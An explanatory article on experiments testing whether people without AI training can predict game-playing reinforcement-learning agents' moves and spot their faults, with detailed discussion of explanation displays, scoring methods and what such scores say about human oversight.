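# Can people predict an AI agent's next move and notice its faults by watching it play?

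## What observers are asked to do, and how it is scored

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Some researchers use agents that play games to study people. They show a volunteer a recording of an agent playing, pause it, and ask what the agent will do next or what is wrong with the way it plays. Most of this work comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to the people who rely on them. The researchers often deliberately recruit volunteers with no training in AI.

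To predict an agent's next move, an observer needs to know how that agent tends to play, including its bad habits. Finding a fault instead requires the observer to know what good play is and be able to tell when the agent falls short of it. Researchers also score the two tasks differently, so a person's percentage on a prediction test is a poor guide to how many faults they would have caught.

### How an agent picks its move

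Most of the agents in these experiments learned to play through reinforcement learning (RL), which means training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number, such as points gained or lost. Training produces a policy, which OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of RL, defines as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. The rule is now usually a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs an action. The agent chooses from its action space, the set of actions open to it at that moment. In Go this is a finite list of moves, while for a robot it can be a continuous range of motions.

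Many policies work through action values. Write *s* for the situation and *a* for an action. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward that follows if it takes *a* in *s* and then carries on playing as it normally does. The agent computes this number for every available action and picks the action with the highest one:

*a\** = argmaxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent of this kind to play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants at each decision point (a moment when it chooses an action). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent values the north-west quadrant at 120, the north-east at 118, the south-west at −40 and the south-east at −300, so it attacks the north-west. A person watching the screen sees the attack and the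 change in the score, but not that the agent valued the north-east only two points lower or expected to do very badly in the south-east. An agent with values of 120, −50, −60 and −70 would have made the same move.

The observer has to infer the agent's rule from a handful of choices, which many different rules could have produced. An error in the agent's internal numbers can also stay hidden if the agent still ranks the right action highest. Some researchers therefore add an explanation display, which is anything shown beside the game to reveal why the agent acts as it does, such as a heat map or a bar chart of expected rewards.

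Some policies involve chance, which also limits prediction. If a policy goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, the best strategy, even for an observer who knows the policy perfectly, is to always answer "left", which will be right 70% of the time in the long run. Anderson's team avoided this problem because their trained agent always took the action with the highest estimated value.

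### The questions put to observers

The most common task is pause-point prediction, in which the researcher stops the play at a decision point and asks what the agent will do next. Anderson and colleagues showed participants the game map, asked which object the agent would attack and why, and revealed the move only after they had answered. Researchers use such predictions to assess an observer's mental model, which is the observer's own understanding of how the agent works. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes people as running this model in their heads to work out what the system will do, even in new situations. A good model should produce good predictions, so prediction accuracy gives researchers an indirect measure of the model.

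Asking observers to predict a player's next move measures their understanding of the player only indirectly, and the wording of the question matters a great deal. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), 314 people watched a recording of two other players at an unfamiliar board game. Researchers stopped the recording at three points and asked where the acting player *should* move next. That question is about the game, so someone who thinks the player is weak could name the best square and still expect a different one. When the player is strong, the best move and the expected move are mostly the same, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether a correct answer came from understanding the player or from being good at the game.

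The information observers are given also matters. In the human study for *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants saw situations from the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man alongside the decision tree (a branching set of if–then rules) that chose the actions. They had to work out which action the tree would select, and their accuracy was the share of answers that matched. This tests whether people can read a rule correctly when it is in front of them. That is a fair test of an explanation, but it doesn't show what people could infer from play alone.

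In games where one player commands many units at once, it is awkward to ask observers to predict "the next action". *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes play in the strategy game MicroRTS by how many units of each type each side has. Its small expert study suggested that participants found the method useful for inspecting high-level strategies. Such opinions, like the five-point trust ratings that *ReShap* also collected, measure how people feel about a tool, not how well they predict actions or find faults.

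Observers can also be asked a coarser question, whether the agent will succeed at all. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) showed participants between half and three quarters of a spacecraft's landing attempt in the game Lunar Lander, then asked whether the landing would succeed. Because observers don't have to predict specific actions, the task is closer to what a supervisor would want to know, but it reveals less about how they think the agent works.

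In the remaining tasks, the observer has to report a bad decision, and sometimes also locate the defect that caused it.

### Failure and fault

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) takes its vocabulary for faults from software engineering. A *failure* is a decision by the agent that the user can see and that falls short of that user's standards, even if the agent later recovers and wins. A *fault*, or bug, is the erroneous reasoning inside the agent that may lead to failures. Khanna's team compare a failure to a symptom and a fault to the disease behind it. In an experiment with an explanation display, *fault localization* means finding the part of the display that reveals the erroneous reasoning.

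Their agent played a custom version of StarCraft II in which two sides buy buildings that produce troops. It planned ahead by predicting the board after its own purchase and its opponent's. At one decision point it predicted that the opponent would have two immortals (a type of troop) in the next round. This was impossible, because there was only one building for immortals and a building can produce only one per round. The false prediction is the fault, and it may or may not lead to a failure. Marines beat immortals in this game, so an agent with that belief might overspend on marines, and a knowledgeable viewer might well object to the purchase. But marines might have been the right purchase anyway, and then nothing on the board would look wrong.

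Someone who sees only the board can report failures and guess at the faults behind them. They may also infer a fault where there is none, since a sound long-term plan may involve a move that looks like a blunder.

If failure means "not good enough" by the user's standards, two users can disagree about the same decision without either being mistaken. Khanna and colleagues therefore told participants that anything they thought was a problem was a problem. But scoring the answers required a key, so they assembled ten instances in which the agent's reasoning was objectively wrong. Participants could earn up to one point for marking the right place in the display and up to one more for describing what was wrong there. Even a reasonable complaint about the agent's choice of strategy would count against them unless it matched an entry in the key.

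### Does control require prediction?

Kandul and colleagues call predictability a prerequisite for effective human control. They argue that a person controls an AI system only if they can prevent its mistakes, or at least step in before the damage is done. Because stepping in takes time, a person who cannot foresee a malfunction will act too late. In their game, for example, a person can no longer correct the spacecraft's landing once it has hit the ground at the wrong angle.

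An overseer may only need to recognise an error once it happens, just as a proofreader can catch misprints without predicting where the next one will fall. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) defines effective oversight as reliable error detection plus effective intervention, which does not require forecasting the system's every output.

The strength of the reply depends on how much time passes between a bad decision and its harm. If an agent drafts a payment that leaves the bank tomorrow, a person who notices the error today can still stop it. If the harm comes at the same moment as the action, noticing the error only helps people record what happened. The reply also assumes that people can recognize a bad output, but In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* cites research indicating that people have difficulty distinguishing accurate outputs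 from inaccurate ones.

The argument for prediction shows at most that an overseer must foresee malfunctions, but in most experiments observers predict ordinary moves. A person might be good at predicting the next square an agent will take and still have little sense of when it is heading for trouble, or the reverse. A high score on next-move prediction is therefore rather weak evidence that someone could keep an agent under control.

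### Chance levels and lazy strategies

An accuracy percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually the chance level, which is the score that blind guessing would earn on average. Chance is 50% with two possible answers, 25% with four, and about 3% with the 36 squares of the board that Koujalgi and colleagues used. An accuracy of 40% is therefore below chance when there are two possible answers, but far above it on that board.

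The number of options affects how much detail right-or-wrong scoring loses, as well as the baseline. Koujalgi's team give the example of a self-driving car approaching a row of traffic cones. "Will it hit any?" has two answers, while "Which one will it hit?" may have dozens. Right-or-wrong scoring gives someone who names the cone next to the one the car hits the same score as someone who names a cone at the far end of the row. When a question is so hard that almost everybody gets it wrong, or so easy that almost everybody gets it right, scores bunch together at the bottom or the top. These floor and ceiling effects can hide a real difference between two groups, such as people who saw an explanation display and people who did not.

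Chance is too low a baseline when one outcome is more common than the others. In the lunar lander experiment, 60% of the recorded landings succeeded, so an observer who answered "success" every time, without looking at the screen, would have scored 60%. Kandul and colleagues report that no participant did this, but an observer who scored 58% would have beaten chance and still done worse than this strategy. The same problem arises in next-move prediction when an agent strongly favours one action.

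The lazy strategy also shows that an observer can predict an agent's moves very accurately and still be poor at finding its faults. Suppose an agent makes the sound move in 98% of its decisions, and an observer who knows the game well always predicts the sound move. The observer's predictions are 98% accurate, but they foresee none of the agent's errors. Seeing the actual move might still alert the observer afterwards, because it differs from what they expected, but only if they attribute the surprise to the agent and not to their own ignorance. Kandul's team call the general condition "inappropriate predictability", and give the example of an observer who recognises proper outcomes well but is blind to errors.

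People can also notice a fault without being able to predict the agent's next move. Another bug that Khanna's team found was a prediction that the health of a player's base would rise over time, which never happens in the game. Anyone who knows the rules can see this is wrong without having any idea what the agent will buy next.

### Recall and precision

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of fault-finding, so researchers use two other numbers. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the observer finds. *Precision* is the share of the observer's reports that are real faults. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them faulty. An observer reviews them all and flags 16 of the faulty decisions and 49 of the 980 sound ones.

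| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is 16/20, or 80%. Precision is 16/65, or about 25%, so about three of every four alarms are false. The observer raised a false alarm on only 5% of the sound decisions, but sound decisions are so much more common than faulty ones that false alarms still outnumber correct ones. Accuracy is 947/1,000, or 94.7%, which is lower than the 98% an observer would score by flagging nothing.

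A more nervous observer might flag 19 of the 20 faulty decisions and 196 of the 980 sound ones. Recall rises to 95% and precision falls to about 9%. Whether this person is any better at spotting faults is a question for signal detection theory, the framework that Langer and colleagues propose for human oversight. It separates *sensitivity*, how well someone tells errors from sound outputs, from *response bias*, how readily they call something an error. The standard measure of sensitivity is

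*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the calmer observer that gives 0.84 + 1.64, and for the nervous one 1.64 + 0.84, so about 2.5 for both. They are equally good at telling faulty decisions from sound ones, and differ only in how much it takes to make them speak up. Which of them one would rather employ depends on the cost of a missed fault against the cost of a false alarm.

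Precision also depends on how often the agent errs. If the calmer observer watches a worse agent, one that makes 200 faulty decisions in 1,000, and keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates, they will flag 160 faulty decisions and 40 sound ones. Their precision rises from 25% to 80%. A precision figure from an experiment with many faults will therefore be too high for a system that rarely errs.

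## Four Towers: predicting an agent with four possible moves

The strategy game with four quadrants comes from an experiment that researchers at Oregon State University ran in September and October 2018 to find out which explanation displays help people with no training in AI understand an agent. To measure understanding, they asked participants to predict each of the agent's moves and, at the end, to describe how the agent worked. Seeing two displays together improved the descriptions, but no display clearly improved the predictions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues report the study in full in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and more briefly in their 2019 paper.

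### The game and the agent

The strategy game StarCraft II offers a player about 10²⁶ possible actions, and people watching such games can miss the decision a researcher wants to ask about. The team therefore built a much smaller game, Four Towers. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map whose four quadrants hold forts, towns, cities and other tanks. Enemies are black and friends are white. The agent cannot skip an attack, even if only friends are left on the map.

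The tank earns points for damaging or destroying an enemy and loses points when it or a friend takes damage. Big forts have more health than small ones and hit harder, so attacking a big fort may earn more points but leaves the tank weaker. When the tank destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The agent died four times in the 14 decisions that participants saw.

Instead of a single value for each action, the agent kept six, one for each kind of reward: damaging an enemy fort, destroying an enemy fort, the same two outcomes for friendly forts, and the same two for towns and cities. Separate neural networks produced the estimates. Writing *c* for a kind of reward, the agent added them up,

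*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c *Q_c*(*s*, *a*)

and took the action with the highest total. In training it adjusted each estimate after every move:

*Q_c*(*s*, *a*) ← 0.9 *Q_c*(*s*, *a*) + 0.1 [*R_c* + 0.9 *Q_c*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *R_c* is the reward of kind *c* that the move just earned, *s′* is the next situation, and *a′* is the move the agent makes there. Each update shifts the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new evidence, and future reward counts for slightly less than immediate reward.

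Some of those next moves were random, because an agent has to try unpromising actions to learn about them. This agent explored 90% of the time at first and 10% of the time by the end of its 30,000 training games. Its random moves sometimes hit friends, so its estimates came to include penalties for future attacks on friends. The random moves stopped when training ended, but the estimates stayed the same. The trained agent seemed never to attack a friend if it had an alternative, yet its estimates still included large penalties for doing so, even when it was considering an attack on an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and treat it as a kind of bug. It is a fault in the sense used in the previous section, and someone who only watched the game would struggle to see it.

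The agent's four values at the first decision point are consistent with this pessimism. Koujalgi and colleagues report them as 31, −28, −284 and −313. The attack it chose earned 121 points, so an estimate of 31 suggests that the agent expected to lose most of that gain later.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

Reward bars show the six estimates behind each total. In the invented example of the previous section, the agent valued an attack on the north-west at 120 and one on the north-east at 118. The bars might break those totals down like this:

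| Kind of reward | Attack north-west | Attack north-east |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 45 | 60 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 110 | 130 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −15 | −30 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −10 | −22 |
| Town or city damaged | −6 | −12 |
| Town or city destroyed | −4 | −8 |
| **Total** | **120** | **118** |

The totals alone show that the agent narrowly preferred the north-west. The bars also show that it expected to earn more from enemies in the north-east, but that larger expected losses among friends there outweighed that gain. The screen showed 24 bars for the four possible attacks. The researchers told participants that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score.

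A saliency map is a heat map that shows which features of the situation affected an estimate most. To make one, the researchers' program changes one object on the game map, leaves everything else alone, and runs the agent's network again. It then measures how far the estimate has moved:

Δ = |*Q_c*(altered situation, *a*) − *Q_c*(actual situation, *a*)|

Suppose the estimate for "enemy fort destroyed" is 110 if the agent attacks the north-west. If the program changes the fort there from enemy to friend and the estimate drops to 10, the difference of 100 makes the fort bright on the friend-or-enemy map. Shrinking the fort from big to small might lower the estimate only to 95, so the fort would be much dimmer on the size map. The program also removed tanks, swapped cities with forts, and raised and lowered each object's health by 30%, keeping whichever health change had the larger effect. This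 produced five maps for each estimate, coloured from black (no effect) through red and yellow to white.

Participants heard that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is accessible but imprecise, since the maps measure sensitivity to changes and nothing in the agent resembles looking. The formula also discards the sign of the change. A bright spot on the health map therefore shows that a fort's health mattered, but not whether more health made the fort a better or worse target, which someone trying to predict the next attack needs to know.

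### Fourteen predictions

The 124 participants came from the university. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI, but the participants were still not typical of the general public, since 63 studied engineering and 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers randomly assigned each laboratory session to one of four groups of about 30 people. The control group saw only the game and the score. The second group also saw saliency maps, the third also saw reward bars, and the fourth also saw both.

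After a 20-minute tutorial, everyone went through the same 14 decisions, predicting each move and giving a reason before seeing it. Their group's displays explaining the move appeared only with the move itself, so they could help only if people learned something about the agent from them and applied it to a later map. Every group had to predict, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of predicting.

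Accuracy at individual decisions ranged from well below the 25% chance level to almost perfect. Nearly everyone predicted the fifth decision correctly, because the map held a single enemy. At least 75% of the control group predicted the second, third and thirteenth decisions correctly without any display. No group did better than 25% on the tenth or twelfth.

On the hard decisions, even 25% is too low a baseline for judging people's predictions. At the tenth decision, one participant described choosing among three big forts. A person who knew only that the agent attacks enemies, and picked one of three enemy forts at random, would be right a third of the time. Participants did worse because many applied a definite but wrong rule. The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, whereas the participant who mentioned the three forts expected it to attack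 the one with the least health. Everyone in the group with only reward bars got this decision wrong.

The maps for the third and fourth decisions both contained an enemy tank. At the third, the tank was the only enemy. Most people gave this as their reason for predicting that the agent would attack it, and it did. At the fourth, there was also an enemy fort to attack, and the tank was threatening an ally. Many participants again chose the tank, some because it had the least health of the enemies and others because it was the greatest danger to the agent's allies. The agent attacked elsewhere instead.

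The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy on the map, although both assumptions would be reasonable about a human player, who might finish off a weak opponent or defend a friend. It may have ignored them because none of its six kinds of reward covers damage to an enemy tank, though Anderson and colleagues do not draw that connection. The agent had attacked a tank at the third decision, which was, if anything, a misleading example for anyone who had just watched it.

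The paper's figures for the fourth decision do not quite agree: it reports that 77% of predictions were wrong, but also counts 19 correct ones, which would be 15% of 124 people. Accuracy was below chance on either figure. About 13 of the 19 people who predicted correctly had seen reward bars, and one of them reasoned that destroying a fort was worth more points than destroying a tank. The two groups with bars were more accurate than the two without them at all three decisions that involved enemy tanks. This is the study's best evidence that a display can help with prediction, and it concerns a preference that the bars showed directly. Most people who had seen the bars still got the fourth decision wrong.

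Nor did practice help. The researchers found no sign that any group became more accurate over the 14 decisions.

### Better descriptions

After making their predictions, participants described in writing the steps in the agent's approach. The researchers gave each description a mental-model score, using a rubric that awarded 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies in preference to friends, and prefers large and healthy targets. Participants earned 5 or 10 extra points for finer observations and lost up to 15 for misconceptions.

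Only the group that saw both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (*p* = 0.005). The paper's table of variances implies that the two groups' averages differed by about 23 points, with a standard deviation of about 31 points within the groups. If the scores were roughly normal, a randomly chosen person who had seen both displays would outscore one from the control group about 70% of the time. That is a sizeable benefit, but many people who saw neither display still described the agent better than people who saw both.

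With the groups pooled, people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than people who did not (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (*p* = 0.086). Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. Some of that advantage may come from the researchers' introduction, which described the bars as predictions of the agent's score. A participant could earn 25 points by repeating that idea without working out anything from the play.

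Other observations are harder to dismiss in this way. Fifteen people, ten of whom had seen saliency maps, noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, for example by attacking whatever it could damage most. Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, described the agent as paranoid. One of them wrote that it seemed afraid of a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to harm its own side.

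The agent's paranoia is the closest the study comes to testing whether people can find faults. About 60 people saw bars showing the inflated penalties, and roughly one in eight of them mentioned the problem. None of the 60 or so people without bars did. The bars seem to have made the hidden fault possible to find, but not obvious. More people may have noticed it than wrote it down, because the question asked for a description rather than a list of defects.

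### No better forecasts

The four groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the agent's moves overall. Koujalgi and colleagues later rescored the predictions, giving credit for near misses, and also found no difference between the groups. Each group, including the one with no display, did best at some decisions. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues later judged reward bars more helpful for prediction than saliency maps, but described every group's results as highly inconsistent.

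Experience with strategy games was also more closely related to describing than to predicting. In the control group, its correlation was 0.44 with the description score but only 0.09 with prediction accuracy. The 0.44 is unreliable because only about five people in that group were not gamers. Across all 124 participants, the correlation with prediction accuracy was 0.05, so gamers had practically no advantage. If familiarity with such games were enough to predict this agent's moves, the 97 experienced players should have shown some advantage.

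At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, people with both displays were the least accurate of the four groups and people with neither were the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues think the group with both displays had too much to take in, and a standard workload questionnaire provides fairly good evidence that these participants were under strain. People who saw reward bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (*p* = 0.007), and those with both displays felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of the two displays would predict.

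Timing records support this. At every decision, people with both displays took longer than the control group's average time plus the extra time each display added when shown alone. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. In their shorter report, Anderson and colleagues counted 17 occasions when someone with both displays ran out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

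Part of the burden came from the experiment's design. People who saw only saliency maps got one row of them, for the action the agent had taken, while people with both displays got four rows, one for every possible action. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of combining two displays with the effect of showing many more maps. A tidier screen might have been much less of a burden.

It is less certain that the strain caused the wrong predictions. By chance alone, each of the four groups would have come last at three or four of the 14 decisions, and the group with both displays came last at three. The control group came first at all three, which is more striking, but the researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the results. The group with both displays was also the most accurate at the tenth and twelfth decisions, although it did no better than chance there. Overload may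 well have hurt some predictions, but it doesn't explain why people who understood the agent better were not, on the whole, better at predicting it.

### Why describing and predicting came apart

The sixth decision suggests a simpler explanation. The agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant in the control group predicted this, "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". A participant with both displays reasoned that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points) and chose the wrong quadrant. Yet under the rubric, the second participant understood the agent better. The agent did generally prefer healthier targets, and the rubric awarded 12.5 points for saying so and deducted 5 for saying that it generally attacked weak ones.

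The control participant predicted the move correctly, but for a reason that fitted this move and was wrong about the agent in general. These are only two people, but their answers show how someone can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The rubric gives credit for knowing the agent's tendencies, while a prediction depends on how those tendencies trade off in a particular case, which the agent settled by adding up six numbers. Someone who knew all four of the rubric's ideas would probably have wrongly expected the agent to attack the healthiest of the similar forts at the tenth decision.

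To predict such cases, a person would need to know something close to the agent's actual weights. That is a lot to learn from 14 examples, especially when the values of two actions are close. A general description could still let someone say with confidence that the agent won't attack a friend while an enemy is available, which may matter more to a supervisor than which of three forts it attacks. But an observer's fluent account of how an agent works is weak evidence that they can predict its next move.

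When explaining their predictions over 14 decisions, participants cited the current state of the map 9 to 12 times on average, depending on the group, and an earlier move by the agent fewer than twice. They may have used lessons from earlier moves without mentioning them, but they seem to have mostly worked out what made sense in the current position, as they would for a player they had never seen before. This would help explain why their predictions didn't improve, and why they failed at decisions where the agent did something most people found odd.

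People who had seen reward bars also often made predictions by imagining the next set of bars and choosing the action with the tallest ones. They did this about 3.5 times each on average, compared with once for people who imagined saliency maps. The method is sensible because the agent does choose by comparing totals, but participants had to guess the bars' heights, and guessing them accurately would require already knowing the agent's preferences. The group that saw only reward bars cited the game map significantly less often than the other groups, so the bars may have drawn their attention away from the game position.

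A later experiment with another game shows that a display can mislead people who treat an accurate record of the agent's last decision as a forecast of its next one. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues gave some of their 69 participants a list of the five moves the agent had rated highest at its previous turn. The list was popular, and picking a move from it was usually a good prediction when the game continued along the same course. When the latest move changed the course of the game, the list was out of date, and people who had it wrongly predicted a move that was on it significantly more often than people who had never seen it.

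The gap in Four Towers might also be partly due to timing. Participants made their predictions while they were still learning about the agent, but wrote their descriptions after seeing all 14 decisions. It would have been fairer to also have them predict the agent's decisions on new maps after writing their descriptions. Their predictions didn't improve over the session, so they probably wouldn't have done much better, though it's possible. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because the groups had about 30 people each and there were floor and ceiling effects at several decisions.

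Dodge and colleagues suspected that people found the agent hard to predict, with or without a display, partly because of how it had learned. It had learned what each action was worth but not how to predict what would happen next in the game, so it had no coherent model of its own for people to grasp. Four Towers could not test this guess because every participant watched the same agent. The guess led the team to build an agent that plans by looking ahead, whose forecasts of the game people could inspect for mistakes.

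## The 36-square board: giving credit for near misses

The agent in Four Towers had only four possible moves, so a random guess had a one-in-four chance of being right. On a larger board almost every guess is wrong, and counting correct answers treats a near miss and a wild guess alike. Koujalgi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an experiment on a board of 36 squares, and proposed several ways of scoring how wrong a prediction is. Their scores reveal more about what people predicted, but provided little evidence that any display helps.

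### The game and its displays

The game is a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board nine squares wide and four high, and the first to get four in a row wins. A player chooses one empty square each turn, so there are at most 36 possible actions. Some squares were already full when people made their predictions, leaving 34 possible actions at the first prediction and 28 at the last. One passage of the paper wrongly gives the number of possible actions as 144, by multiplying the 36 squares by the four pieces in a winning line.

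For each square, the agent's neural network estimated the chances of winning, losing and drawing after a move there. The value of a square was the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a value of 0.21 means the estimated chance of winning was 21 percentage points higher than the estimated chance of losing.

The three explanation displays arranged these values differently. One showed the values of all the squares in a column for each past decision, another drew a small chart of each square's value over time, and the third sorted the squares from best to worst. The researchers recruited 86 people at Oregon State University, none of them computer science students, and randomly assigned them to eight groups, one for every combination of displays, including none. Each group had only 8 to 13 people.

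Participants first watched the agent play three games against different opponents. In a fourth game, after each side had made one move, they had to name the square the agent would take next and explain why. They did this for four of its moves. They could rewind the game and look at the displays for earlier decisions, but saw nothing about the next move until they had answered.

### Three hard moves and an easy one

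In the table below, the letter of each square gives its column and the number gives its row.

| Prediction | Agent's move | Most common answer | Agent's ranking of that answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F2 | E2 (24 people) | 18th of 34 | 10 of 86 |
| 2 | D2 | G3 (53 people) | 4th of 32 | 3 of 86 |
| 3 | G2 | E2 (38 people) | 1st of 30 | 3 of 86 |
| 4 | E2 | E2 (77 people) | 1st of 28 | 77 of 86 |

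For the fourth prediction, the paper's text gives 80 correct answers, or 93%, while a figure caption gives 89.5%, which is 77 people. The text must be wrong, because it conflicts with the paper's figures for how far down the agent's ranking each group's answers fell on average. Six of the eight groups fell short of a perfect score, so each had at least one wrong answer. Two of those six had at least two, because their total shortfall was more than one person could have caused even by naming the worst square on the board. That makes at least eight wrong answers, which rules out 80 correct ones but fits 77.

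Blind guessing would be right about 3% of the time, or for two or three people out of 86. Participants were right four times as often as that on the first prediction, but did no better than chance on the second and third. Of the 93 correct answers in the experiment, 77 came from the fourth prediction.

At the first prediction, the agent had one piece at E1, in the middle of the top row. The most popular answer was the square directly below it, but the agent favoured diagonals and took F2. One participant had noticed this habit in the earlier games and mentioned F2 and D2, the agent's first and third choices, as possibilities, but answered with a different square.

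The agent now had E1 and F2, and 53 people expected it to extend that diagonal to G3 for three in a row. Instead it took D2, which made no row of three but gave it two pieces on each of three different lines. After the opponent's reply, the board looked like this, with the agent playing X:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | | X | | | | |
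| **2** | | | O | X | | X | | | |
| **3** | | | | O | | | | | |
| **4** | | | O | | | | | | |

Several squares would now give the agent three of the four pieces it needs in a line. E2 and G2 are nearly equivalent, since by taking either one the agent threatens to win with the other. The agent valued E2 most highly, and 38 people named it, but the agent took G2. Those 38 may have understood the agent's position very well, but they scored the same as someone who named a far corner.

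The opponent then failed to block E2, so the agent could win at once. People could predict the winning move without knowing anything about this particular agent, as long as they knew the rules and assumed it would take a win.

The agent's choice of G2 over its top-ranked square was probably due to chance. The experiment followed an agent design from *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), in which the agent turns its values into probabilities and draws a move at random, favouring higher-valued squares. That paper set the amount of randomness to 0.1. In the usual form of this rule, a square's probability is proportional to e^(*V*/0.1), where *V* is its value. The best and second-best squares at the first prediction had values of 0.2118 and 0.2009, so the agent would have been only about 1.1 times as likely to choose the best as the second-best.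 If the agent on the 36-square board worked this way, even an observer who knew every value exactly would often have named the wrong square.

The displays could not have given participants the answer to the third prediction either. The latest values they showed came from the agent's previous decision, when it had ranked G2 seventh and E2 eighth. The agent's move to D2 then helped make E2 its first choice and G2 its second. To predict this, a participant would have had to work out how the new piece changed the values of the squares around it. But at the fourth prediction, E2 had already been at the top of the previous list, so anyone who trusted the old values would have been right.

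### Measuring how wrong an answer is

Koujalgi and colleagues use the agent's own values to decide how much credit a wrong answer deserves. If *a* is the move the agent made and *p* is the move a participant predicted, the *loss in value* is

*LV* = *V*(*a*) − *V*(*p*)

At the first prediction, the penalty for naming the second-best square is 0.2118 − 0.2009 = 0.0109. At the second, the best square had a value of 0.2438 and the next 0.2011, so the penalty for the same mistake is 0.0427, about four times as large. The agent's values for its top two squares were close at the first prediction and somewhat further apart at the second.

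*Loss in rank* uses only the order of the squares. It is the number of places between the agent's move and the predicted one in the agent's ranking:

*LR* = |*R*(*a*) − *R*(*p*)|

where *R* is a square's position in the ranking. The paper prints the formula without the absolute value, which would make the loss negative for a lower-ranked square, but its reported losses are positive. Both of the second-best squares above have a loss in rank of 1. Ranks are easier to interpret when an agent's values have no natural unit, but they hide whether the agent saw a large difference between two moves or hardly any.

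The researchers also grouped ranks into letter grades like those used in American schools, with a separate category above A for exact matches. The table shows the grades for the first prediction as an example. Its last column gives the number of people who would fall into each category if all 86 picked an empty square at random.

| Grade | Rank of predicted square | Participants | Expected from blind guessing |
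|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| A | 2–4 | 23 | 7.6 |
| B | 5–8 | 14 | 10.1 |
| C | 9–12 | 0 | 10.1 |
| D | 13–16 | 11 | 10.1 |
| F | 17–34 | 28 | 45.5 |

With right-or-wrong scoring, ten people succeeded and 76 failed. The grades show that 33 people named one of the agent's four favourite squares, three times as many as would have done so by blind guessing. Of the 28 people who got an F, 24 gave the same answer, E2, so they shared one mistaken idea about the agent.

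A fourth measure scores a whole group at once. The researchers treat each prediction as a vote, rank the squares by their votes, and compare this ranking with the agent's. Agreement near the top counts most. The measure is a modified form of rank-biased overlap and runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The standard version gave 0.57 to a group in which everyone had correctly predicted the winning move, because that group's list contained only one square. It gave 0.65 to a group in which somebody had been wrong. The modified version gives the two groups 1 and 0.955, respectively.

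This measure still does not account for how many votes each square received. A group that splits ten to one between two squares gets the same score as a group that splits six to five. The measure also gives one score per group rather than one per person, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a difference between groups is larger than the ordinary variation among people.

### What the finer scores changed

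On the second prediction, people were right about as often as they would have been by guessing at random, but the squares they chose were much closer in rank to the agent's move. The average loss in rank ranged from 3.9 to 5.2 across the groups, compared with 15.5 for a random choice among the 32 empty squares. This is the best argument for partial credit, because right-or-wrong scoring makes it look as if people had no idea what the agent would do, when most of them had named a square it rated highly.

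However, they might have done this without learning anything about the agent. A person who had never seen it play could still guess that a good move would be near its existing pieces and extend a line. The experiment had no comparison group of such people, since even the participants without a display had watched three games. A low loss may therefore show only that the participant and the agent both had reasonable ideas about the game.

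Partial credit also didn't remove the floor and ceiling effects. Koujalgi and colleagues distinguish scores that bunch because the scoring treats all wrong answers alike from scores that bunch because people gave the same answer. The second kind occurred with the winning move and with the second prediction, where 53 people named G3. Right-or-wrong scoring puts all 53 at the floor, and letter grades give them all an A, near the ceiling, because any scoring rule gives identical answers the same score.

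A group can do best on one measure and worst on the other. Averaged over the four predictions, people who saw only the best-to-worst display had the smallest loss in rank of any group, 3.9 places, but the largest loss in value, 0.077. The difference comes from the fourth prediction, where at least two of the ten people in this group missed the winning move. The group's average loss in rank on that prediction was 2.8 places, less than several groups lost on harder predictions. Its average loss in value was 0.168, the largest of any group on any prediction, because the agent rated winning at once far above playing elsewhere.

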